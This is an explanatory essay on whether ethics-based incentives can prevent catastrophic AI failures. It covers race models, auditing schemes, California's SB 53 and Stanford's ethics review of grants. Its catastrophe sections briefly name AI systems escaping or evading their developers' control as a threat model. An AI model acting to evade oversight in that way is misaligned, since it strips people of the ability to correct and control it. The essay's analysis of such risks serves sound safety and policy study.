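# Can ethics-based incentives reliably prevent catastrophic AI failures?

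## What the incentives are, and what they would have to prevent

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) respond to pay, publications, market share and their colleagues' respect. For about a decade, companies, universities and governments have tried to reward ethical conduct as well. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 70 documents on principles of AI ethics had appeared in the previous three years. Ethics programmes, which accompany these principles, are organised efforts (review, training, boards, codes, prizes) to make the people who build AI weigh its effects on others. A pipeline of incentives is a series of such rewards and conditions, running from the first research grant to the release of a product. It can do much good and still fail to prevent a catastrophe, because a catastrophe differs in several ways from the harms that most ethics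 programmes address.

### Where ethical conduct can earn a reward

The American computer scientists Jenkins, Lopresti and Mitchell (2020) made an early call to change the rewards for AI work in their white paper *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the chief motive in industry is to be first to develop and sell a new product, that the chief motive in universities is to publish the newest result, and that ethical consequences come second and "cannot compete with profits or citations". They wanted the reward systems for products and publishing to treat ethics as a guiding principle, and they wanted funding for university research that combines computing with law, business and the social sciences. Their single paragraph on incentives names no mechanism apart from this funding.

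Ethics-based incentives are easy to imagine at each stage of AI work. A university can require a course on the social effects of computing for a computer-science degree. A funder can reserve grants for projects that include a study of possible harms. A conference can ask authors how others might misuse their results before it accepts a paper, and a company can consider an engineer's record in safety reviews when hiring or promoting. A developer can withhold a system or release it in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. OpenAI cited safety and security concerns, and shared the model with a few research partners.

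Purchasing and reputation become incentives once a product is on the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use an AI chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay the company that supplies the underlying model for more safety training.

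*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, sorts the possible incentives into four kinds. Social incentives are praise and criticism, which can change how a company sees its risks and opportunities. Economic incentives may come from governments, philanthropists, other companies or consumers, and can increase the market share of systems that meet a given norm. Legal incentives forbid certain kinds of development and punish violations with fines or worse. Domain-specific incentives offer something that AI companies in particular want, such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

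In the sense that matters for preventing catastrophes, an incentive is voluntary if a developer can avoid it without legal penalty by declining to take part or by leaving. Most of what ethics programmes offer is voluntary in this sense. A developer can ignore criticism, turn down a grant or do without early access to chips, but it cannot legally opt out of a prohibition.

### What counts as a catastrophe

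The ethics literature describes serious harms, most of them frequent. Morley and colleagues list concerns including a tool for predicting reoffending that was no more accurate than people with little criminal-justice expertise, predictive policing that led to more arrests of people of colour, and free phone apps that asked for far more personal data than paid ones.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measured the difference in emphasis across 3,550 papers, 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from AI safety. Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, exclusion and toxic content, especially bias in automated decisions. Safety papers focused on risks from capabilities that AI systems may develop, and the language of catastrophe appeared mainly in these papers. The comparison is based on titles and abstracts, which one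 of the two authors sorted into categories. It concerns research rather than company programmes, so it is only indirect evidence of what an ethics board or a training course covers.

A catastrophic AI failure is a single event, or a linked series of events, that an AI system or its misuse causes and that brings mass casualties, extreme economic damage or an irreversible loss of control. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, trace such events to four sources:

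- malicious use, as when terrorists get an AI system's help in making a pathogen;
- competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems;
- accidents inside the complex organisations that build AI;
- AI systems that escape their developers' control.

California's Senate Bill 53, a state law of September 2025, sets safety duties for the largest AI developers. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight,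 a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* paraphrases it as more than fifty deaths. The 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. If an advanced model gave expert help with a similar attack, the deaths alone would fall well short of the threshold, but the injuries would exceed it more than a hundred times over.

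Developers also write their own definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which reserves the word for outcomes with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". That wording contains no number, so the company decides when an outcome is large enough.

### Why ordinary incentives grip less well

Reputation depends on repeated observation. A chatbot that insults customers does so many times a week, so the company that runs it soon learns whether its remedies work. Catastrophes are rare, so efforts to prevent them get almost no feedback. Suppose one developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and another runs 0.1%. The riskier developer still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, against 99% for the safer one. Customers and investors who look only at this record can hardly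 tell the two apart, so the safer developer gets little credit for the money it spent on safety. Askell and colleagues add that learning from failures after release is a poor strategy when the failure may be irreversible. Smaller incidents can supply some of the missing feedback if somebody detects and reports them.

Most of the loss from a catastrophe would also fall on people who neither built the system nor bought it. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people other than those who decide whether to prevent it. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Their AI example is a system with a faulty objective in critical infrastructure. They also mention future generations, who cannot punish a company. Everyday AI harms can fall on outsiders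 too, as when a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment hurts the accused and not the court that bought it. But in a catastrophe, outsiders would bear nearly all of the loss, and the developer may be unable to pay for it.

If five of six companies remove the bias from their hiring software, most of the applicants who would have suffered are better off, even though the sixth company failed. But one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine several research groups that could each publish an AI system with biological skills. If a single group judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, it can publish alone, and the least cautious group then decides the outcome for everybody. An incentive that improves average conduct may not change what that group does, and a voluntary incentive is the easiest kind for it to ignore.

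Even a developer with good motives can fail. Incentives affect what people want to do, but part of the difficulty is knowing how to do it. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, are hard to interpret, and Askell and colleagues warn that a company that is overconfident about its system may spend too little on reducing the risk without meaning to cut corners. A reward for caution helps such a company only if it leads to better tests.

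### How much "reliably" demands

A calculation with illustrative, unmeasured numbers shows how high the standard is. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the California law, so this example uses six. Suppose each developer has probability *p* of avoiding a catastrophe in any one year, and failures are independent. Over ten years, six developers accumulate 60 developer-years, so the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is *p*⁶⁰.

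If six developers each have a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe in any given year, and their risks are independent, the chance of a decade without one is about 55%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it rises to about 94%. To bring it to 99%, each developer would have to hold its yearly risk to about one in 6,000.

By the same arithmetic, one careless company can greatly reduce the chance of ten safe years. If five developers reach 99.9% but the sixth reaches only 95%, the chance is about 57%, compared with 94% if all six reach 99.9%. That is nearly as low as if all six were at 99%. A programme that raises the five most willing companies from 99% to 99.9% still helps if the sixth stays out and remains at 95%, since the chance rises from about 36% to about 57%. But even if the five became perfectly safe, the sixth alone would limit the chance to about 60%.

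The 55% figure depends on the strong assumption that the six fail independently. If they failed only together, say because all of them relied on the same flawed safety technique, the chance of ten safe years at 99% would be about 90%. Dependence could also lower the chance, because a developer that races its rivals may reduce their safety as well as its own, to below 99%.

Nobody could confirm the higher standard by waiting, either. It would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to show, from the record alone and with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk per developer is no more than 0.1%. Six companies would need 500 years to build that record. Confidence has to come from other sources, such as tests, inspections of how a developer works, or arguments that outsiders can check.

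### Whether voluntary incentives could be enough

The argument that incentives could reliably prevent catastrophic AI failures rests on the economics of product safety, which Askell and colleagues set out and then qualify. If customers know and care how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or do not buy it. Unsafe products also damage a company's reputation and invite lawsuits and burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore invest in safety voluntarily. Many people inside companies also care about the effects of their work, which generally pushes companies toward safety too.

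Tsoy develops the argument for AI in a mathematical model. One provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then make their own safety investments and, finally, compete for customers. Each unit a firm produces costs *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety-training data, *b* is the size of the safety penalty that more data can reduce, β measures how easily the system learns, and *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training. More safety data therefore reduces accidents and costs, but each additional batch helps less than the one before.

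A firm in this model profits when its own costs fall and loses when its rivals' costs fall. Competition generally drives the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. This result supports market incentives and does not depend on ethics. However, the provider may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full value of the safety it creates. A legal minimum standard raises safety investment in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

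Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and analyzes only lower-impact errors. This limit is built into the model, because its firms invest in safety to avoid losses that they bear themselves. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are also in the provider's position, where Tsoy's model predicts the possible shortfall.

A larger group of authors holds that voluntary incentives help but need legal backing. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) acknowledges that frontier developers are in the best position to invent new safety practices,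 since they employ many of the leading researchers, but predicts that the market will push them to underinvest in safety.

The legislators behind the California law reasoned similarly. They acknowledged in its opening findings that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, but they required reporting because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Voluntary schemes do attract participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts at least 20 developers that have published reports under a voluntary G7 scheme. It also cites researchers' view that the problems of self-governance call for outside audits, verification and common standards.

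A harsher view is that voluntary programmes delay the laws that would work. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall government regulation. Morley and colleagues point out that ethical principles have no legal grounding, so a company can switch principles when convenient. They describe the resulting abuses with two terms from their co-author Luciano Floridi. "Ethics shopping" is choosing principles that justify what a company already does, and "ethics bluewashing" is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to make a company look more ethical than it is.

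These observations show that companies had an opportunity, and sometimes a motive, to use ethics programmes to delay laws, but not that any particular programme did so. Showing that would require knowing what legislators would have done without the programme. There are also counterexamples, such as Microsoft, which sold facial-recognition technology but asked in 2018 for regulation that would oblige companies to reduce its risks. And a programme that a company starts for the wrong reason may still prevent some harm.

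### Whether catastrophe is the right test

Some critics would reject this standard altogether. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. But they object to reasoning that multiplies a small probability of human extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, so that no present wrong can ever matter as much. The probabilities come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, and the critics consider their precision false. Meanwhile, attention and money move away from discrimination, the conditions of data workers and the environmental harm from computing. They think companies benefit because safety research lets them appear responsible while avoiding accountability for harms they are causing now.

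Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a threshold like California's. Fifty people dead or badly hurt is the scale of an industrial accident, and asking whether a programme would prevent such an event doesn't require assigning any value to future generations. A programme can fail this test and still be useful. An ethics board that stops a biased lending tool has done its job, but it would be a mistake to cite that success as evidence about pandemics or cyberattacks.

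The two sets of concerns also overlap more than the quarrel suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both literatures address opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, so an outside auditor with access to a developer's records could serve both. But sharing problems doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget, so the objection still has some force there. Unlike Müller and Spielkamp, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes catastrophic risks as the neglected ones, which competing AI firms largely put off dealing with until they arrive.

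One of the critics' arguments supports keeping the test. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the prospect of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains, threatens no company's near-term profits, because profits are safe if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. If they are right, then even if the profit motive works well to stop chatbots from insulting users, it gives developers little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

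## Rewards and penalties in a model of the AI race

A developer that gives up speed for safety may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large a reward or penalty has to be to outweigh that loss. Most numbers in such models are assumed, not measured, so the models are mainly useful for finding the conditions under which an incentive would work.

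### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or careless. If both make the same choice, they split the prize equally. If only one is careless, it moves faster and wins the whole prize. Each careless developer has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, which leaves both developers with nothing.

Two careful developers get 50 each. If only one is careful, the careless one has an 80% chance of winning 100, for an expected payoff of 80, and the careful one gets 0. If both are careless, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so each has an expected payoff of 64% of 50, or 32.

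| A developer's expected winnings | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 0 |
| It is careless | 80 | 32 |

Being careless raises a developer's expected payoff whatever its rival does, by 30 if the rival is careful and by 32 if the rival is careless. Both developers therefore choose to be careless and expect 32 each, although both would prefer the 50 each would get if both were careful. When both are careless, the chance of a disaster is 36%.

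A reward of more than 32 for care makes care the better choice, whether the rival is careful or careless. With a reward of 20, carelessness still yields at least 10 more than care. The necessary reward grows with the prize, so if winning were worth $100 billion, each careful developer would have to receive more than $32 billion.

A penalty for carelessness changes a developer's choice only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 32. If an inspector catches every careless developer, a fine of 33 is enough. If the inspector catches one in four, the fine has to exceed 128, which is more than the whole prize. A developer with no assets except its winnings could not pay that. If its rival is careless, such a developer would still expect to gain more from being careless than from being careful, which would earn it nothing, unless detection were certain.

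### A longer race among many developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a longer race in a whole population of developers. Their method, evolutionary game theory, doesn't assume that anyone calculates the best choice. Developers try out strategies and tend to copy those that earn more. The race works as follows:

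1. Developers meet in pairs, and a careful developer needs about 100 rounds to finish.
2. In each round, a developer is either safe, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps. In the main example *s* is 1.5.
3. The pair divides a market income of 4 per round in proportion to speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and the two split it if they tie.
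4. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster, which destroys everything it has earned but takes nothing from its rival.

With *s* at 1.5 and *p* at 60%, two developers that are always safe each earn about 51 per round, averaged over the race, and two that are always unsafe each earn about 31. But when an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe developer earns about 61 and the safe one earns less than 1. These payoffs produce the same dilemma as the two-developer game.

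Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 developers. Developers repeatedly compare their earnings with another's and copy the other's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns. In the main example, this probability is 50% when the two earn the same and about 73% when the other earns 100 more. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculated the share of time the population spends with each strategy.

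Two thresholds for *p* follow. Because the prize is so large that the other payments hardly matter, a pair of unsafe developers that escapes disaster earns *s* times as much as a safe pair. The safe pair is better off when (1 − *p*)*s* is less than 1, or when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. For safety to spread, however, safe developers have to do well against both kinds of rival. They get half the prize against each other and almost nothing against unsafe rivals, so safety spreads more readily than unsafe development only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

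At *s* = 1.5, safe development spreads without help if the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development takes over, even though developers would earn more if all were safe. Below 33%, unsafe development takes over and also earns developers more.

Han and colleagues tested a reciprocal strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it made no difference in their model because the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it until the end.

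### Where rewards and penalties work

In this model, developers create incentives for each other by slowing down or speeding up their rivals. A punishing developer always acts safely and slows down any rival that acted unsafely in the previous round. In practice, it might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate with it. A rewarding developer also always acts safely, and speeds up a rival that acted safely, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows the developer that does it somewhat.

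Penalties work under fairly weak conditions. If punishers can halt an unsafe rival, punishment has the advantage over unsafe development at every risk level above 33%, even if the punishers also halt themselves. Slowing the rival without halting it works in only part of the range between 33% and 78%.

Rewards improve on ordinary safe conduct only if they add more speed than they take away. The threshold for *p* then becomes 1 − (1 + gain − loss)/(3*s*), so a reward that adds 3 and takes away 1.5 lowers the threshold from 78% to 44%. With these values and a 75% risk, Han and colleagues found less unsafe development under rewards than under penalties, but penalties did at least as well in most of the range.

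Han and colleagues' results stayed the same when they added a chance in each round that an unsafe developer would be caught and lose that round's income. This fine was too small to matter because the income was only a share of 4, while the prize for winning was 10,000. The penalties that worked slowed unsafe developers down, which took away their chance of winning.

The main argument for rewards is that they do no damage where the risk is low. Below the 33% threshold, cheap and powerful penalties still suppressed unsafe development, even though developers as a group would have earned more by developing unsafely. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they found none under rewards. They therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when a high risk is clear early on, as it may be with new aircraft or medical products.

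This advice depends on the model measuring the common good as the sum of developers' earnings. At *s* = 1.5, unsafe development counts as better for society even at a 30% risk of disaster, because only the developer loses anything. If each disaster also did outside harm worth ten times a careful developer's share of the prize, safety would, in the model's own terms, become the better collective choice at a risk of about 3% rather than 33%. Most of the penalties that Han and colleagues count as over-regulation would then be justified.

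### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with 338 people recruited online. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payment. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money but risked losing everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

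Before the experiment, the researchers expected more safe choices at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The rival's conduct mattered more. When the race was level and a player had chosen safely in the previous round, the odds of that player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. All of these patterns came from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

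If companies behaved like these participants, a larger expected loss might increase their caution less than calculated, and confidence in the rival's restraint might increase it more than calculated. The experiment is weak evidence for either claim about real incentives, because it contained no rewards, fines or inspectors, and a disaster hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

Language models are a poor substitute for human participants in this game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play it. Some could recall the rules but failed to track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and describing the game in a different but equivalent way could change their choices.

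### Hidden carelessness and poor auditors

Rewards depend on detecting carelessness as much as penalties do. In the two-developer game, suppose a careless developer has a 75% chance of passing as careful and collecting the reward. Being careful then raises a developer's expected reward by only a quarter of the full amount, so the reward has to exceed 128, the same threshold as for a fine with a 25% chance of detection.

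Auditors could supply the missing information, but they need a reason to check thoroughly. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) adds 50 auditors to a version of the race model with 50 AI companies. Every company has to use an auditor, so the audit is a legal duty, not a voluntary incentive. A good auditor spends 1 unit more than a poor one and detects 60% of unsafe companies, while a poor one detects none. Companies can tell good auditors from poor ones, but the government can't. Many companies learn to be safe only when they face a good auditor.

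The table shows what an auditor of such companies earns under three ways of paying it, with a payment of 1.2.

| Payment by the government | Good auditor earns | Poor auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| The same fee for every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| A fee that the government takes back if the auditor missed unsafe conduct | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee sustains poor auditors because they collect it without the expense of checking companies properly. A bounty doesn't sustain good auditing either, though it seems more efficient because the government pays only for results. Once a good auditor has deterred its companies from being unsafe, it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty, so auditors stop investing and the companies become unsafe again. Good auditing is profitable only with a fee that the government can take back, provided the fee exceeds the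 extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 in the model.

Even with this payment, some auditors in the simulations drifted back to poor work once companies were behaving well, and the benefits were weaker with 10 companies than with 50. The government also has to discover what an auditor missed, which is hardest for catastrophic risks because they give so little feedback.

Bova and colleagues also compared auditors with a government regulator that detects unsafe companies equally well. The regulator reduced risk more, eliminating unsafe development wherever safety was collectively preferable. The researchers still favour auditors when the risk is uncertain, because the regulator also slowed many companies whose risk-taking was worth it. But they add that over-regulation stops mattering much once the harm to outsiders is large enough, so their case for auditors is weakest for catastrophes.

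Late detection can do as much damage as no detection. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop advancing a technology. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its plan) where both continue until disaster strikes. If each firm also thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends this way.

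### Who would pay

A reward costs the funder most when it works, because the funder then has to pay every developer. In the simple game, this means paying each of the two developers more than 32, or more than 64 in total, to remove a 36% chance of disaster. For a funder that cares only about preventing disasters, that is worth paying if a disaster would cost it more than about 178, nearly twice the prize. The main cost of a penalty that works is inspection, since the penalty itself is never collected.

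In the model of Han and colleagues, rival developers lose speed when they give rewards. Safe developers that accept rewards but give none always do better than those that give them, so the givers remain rare. Rewards still help because they make it easier for safe development to displace unsafe development before these free riders take over. When Han and colleagues allowed both incentives at once, developers that punished displaced those that rewarded, and the result was much the same as with punishment alone.

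A government has a stronger reason to pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person. He calculates that such a risk over the next two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified even if future generations were given no weight. Sums this large could match a very large prize, but an award for the best ethics paper could not. However harmless rewards are, the case for them fails if nobody funds them.

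### Disasters that nobody survives

Developers in an evolutionary model learn by seeing which strategies succeed. If the first disaster ends the race for everybody, nobody can copy the careful developers or collect a fine afterwards. Penalties would therefore have to target careless conduct before it causes harm.

However, a developer has a reason to be careful if a disaster threatens everything it owns. Suppose a disaster in the two-developer game also destroys each developer's existing business, and both businesses are worth the same amount. Whatever its rival does, a developer still does better by being careless if each business is worth less than 150, and by being careful if each is worth more than 200. Between 150 and 200, each developer does best by matching the other, so both may be careful or both careless.

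Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern in a richer model, where two firms can slow down, pause and resume. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without government intervention. In between, both racing and restraint are possible. The result counts in favour of voluntary restraint, because developers in the middle range need only confidence in each other, not a reward or penalty. Hidden progress undermines that confidence, because the longer a firm can keep new capabilities hidden from its rival, the more it gains by breaking an understanding that both will slow down.

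*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and that favor speed more as their number grows. Above a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. However, if one firm in the model can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too.

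### Races that happen only once

If two developers expect to race again, each can threaten to be careless in every later race once the other has been careless. In the two-developer game, a developer that breaks the agreement to be careful gains 30 now but loses 18 in every later race. The threat deters this if each developer values the next race at least 62.5% as much as the present one, a disaster ends only the current race, and each can see when the other has been careless.

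If the winner's lead is permanent, there is no later race in which to carry out the threat. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models assume the winner takes everything, though several advanced AI systems might coexist. It also mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits widely.

Sharing the prize would change the incentives even in a single race, without any reward or fine. If the loser in the two-developer game received more than 40% of the prize whenever there was no disaster, each developer would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did. But an agreement to share would have to bind both developers, and the one more confident of winning would have less reason to sign.

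In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also traces most of the danger to the prize for leading. He modelled three developers moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a published scenario and does not present them as estimates. In the model, racing carries a higher risk of catastrophe than a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. Removing the contest for leadership closes more than 90% of that gap. The share falls to 65% if he averages the effect of removing the contest before and after removing the developers' disregard for the risk they impose on each other.

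In Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieved much less than the same restraint by all three, because the rivals slowed down only part of the way. Extra safety work without a limit on speed also left most of the danger. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under the common rule.

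## Ethics conditions and prizes in AI research

In the race models, a reward for care has to compete with the value of a whole market. University researchers compete mainly for grants and publications, which are worth less, so funders and conferences may be able to influence them with smaller incentives. Stanford University has attached an ethics condition to AI grants since 2020, and NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, attached one to publication that same year.

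### A grant that depends on an ethics review

American universities have institutional review boards to protect research participants. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. Many AI projects study algorithms rather than people, so the boards often decline to review them. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review, which they designed to fill this gap. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a large grant programme for the university's researchers and doesn't release a grant until the review is complete.

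Researchers attach a statement, usually about a page long, to their application. In the first part, they describe the risks to the society their work is meant for, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because researchers had tended to name a problem and then argue it was unlikely.

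HAI judges the applications on their merits and sends a faculty panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each application, write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the score. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, and decides which projects can go ahead and which need a reply from the researchers first. Those researchers answer in writing or talk to one of the chairs, more than once if necessary. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

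One team wanted to develop sensors that detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use such sensors for surveillance, but they promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection during the study but not what might happen after the technology went on sale. The panel recommended the grant after the researchers promised to explain the privacy-preserving parts of their design in every paper from the project. Those papers may persuade others to copy the design, but an employer who wants surveillance can still choose a different one.

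### The first-year evaluation

In the first year, the panel reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which pay for early work. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects. It eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 projects (66%). They also interviewed sixteen researchers from 15 projects for 30 to 60 minutes each. All survey respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the version published in a scientific journal, gives 95% confidence intervals of 87–100% for willingness and 37–77% for influence. Among researchers whom the panel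 had asked for a reply, 67% reported an influence. Among those who had passed without a further exchange, 37% would go through the review again only if they had to.

The interviews suggested a more modest effect. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One of them, an engineer, was reconsidering a whole project on buildings to make privacy its main question. Six said it was too early in their projects to tell, though they expected some effect. Five saw no change, and one said the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

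The confidence intervals cover only chance variation among respondents. They don't account for the 12 projects with no response, or for the applicants who said they had chosen this grant programme because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand and no comparison group. They also measured what researchers said about their designs rather than any reduction in harm. 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which may explain some of the review's popularity but is even further from a measure of harm.

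The written record is better evidence because it doesn't depend on researchers' memories. Bernstein and colleagues categorized the issues raised in the 35 seed proposals and in the panel's comments on them. For each of the six most common issues, the table gives the number of proposals in which the researchers raised it and the number in which the panel did.

| Issue | Researchers | Panel |
|---|---|---|
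| Data, participants or users who don't represent the population | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the ordinary review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Including affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use, where others turn the technology to harmful ends | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

In 26 of the 35 proposals, panel members identified a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. So the review added to what the researchers would have thought of alone, even if many of these risks were small.

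### After five years

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the US National Science Foundation. Bias was a risk in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening existing inequities in 60%.

The misuse figure is the most relevant to catastrophes. One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing their statement that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. The panel's organisers then began developing a framework for handling the misuse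 of AI in biomedicine. The condition on the grant led these researchers to take a dangerous use more seriously, but HAI offered no evidence on whether their precautions would stop someone determined to make poisons.

The review continues in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Applicants must submit a one-page ethics statement, and the panel's recommendation is one of the selection criteria. Only Stanford faculty can lead a project.

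Government funding could extend the idea much further. Daily Nous' *Legislation Makes Ethical and Societal Issues Part of NSF Award Process* describes a section of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 US law, that directs the NSF to engage with the ethical and societal aspects of the research it funds. HAI advised the NSF to expand the statement applicants already write about the benefits of their research to include possible harms.

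### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a section on the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, both good and bad. The section didn't count toward the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that it didn't apply to them.

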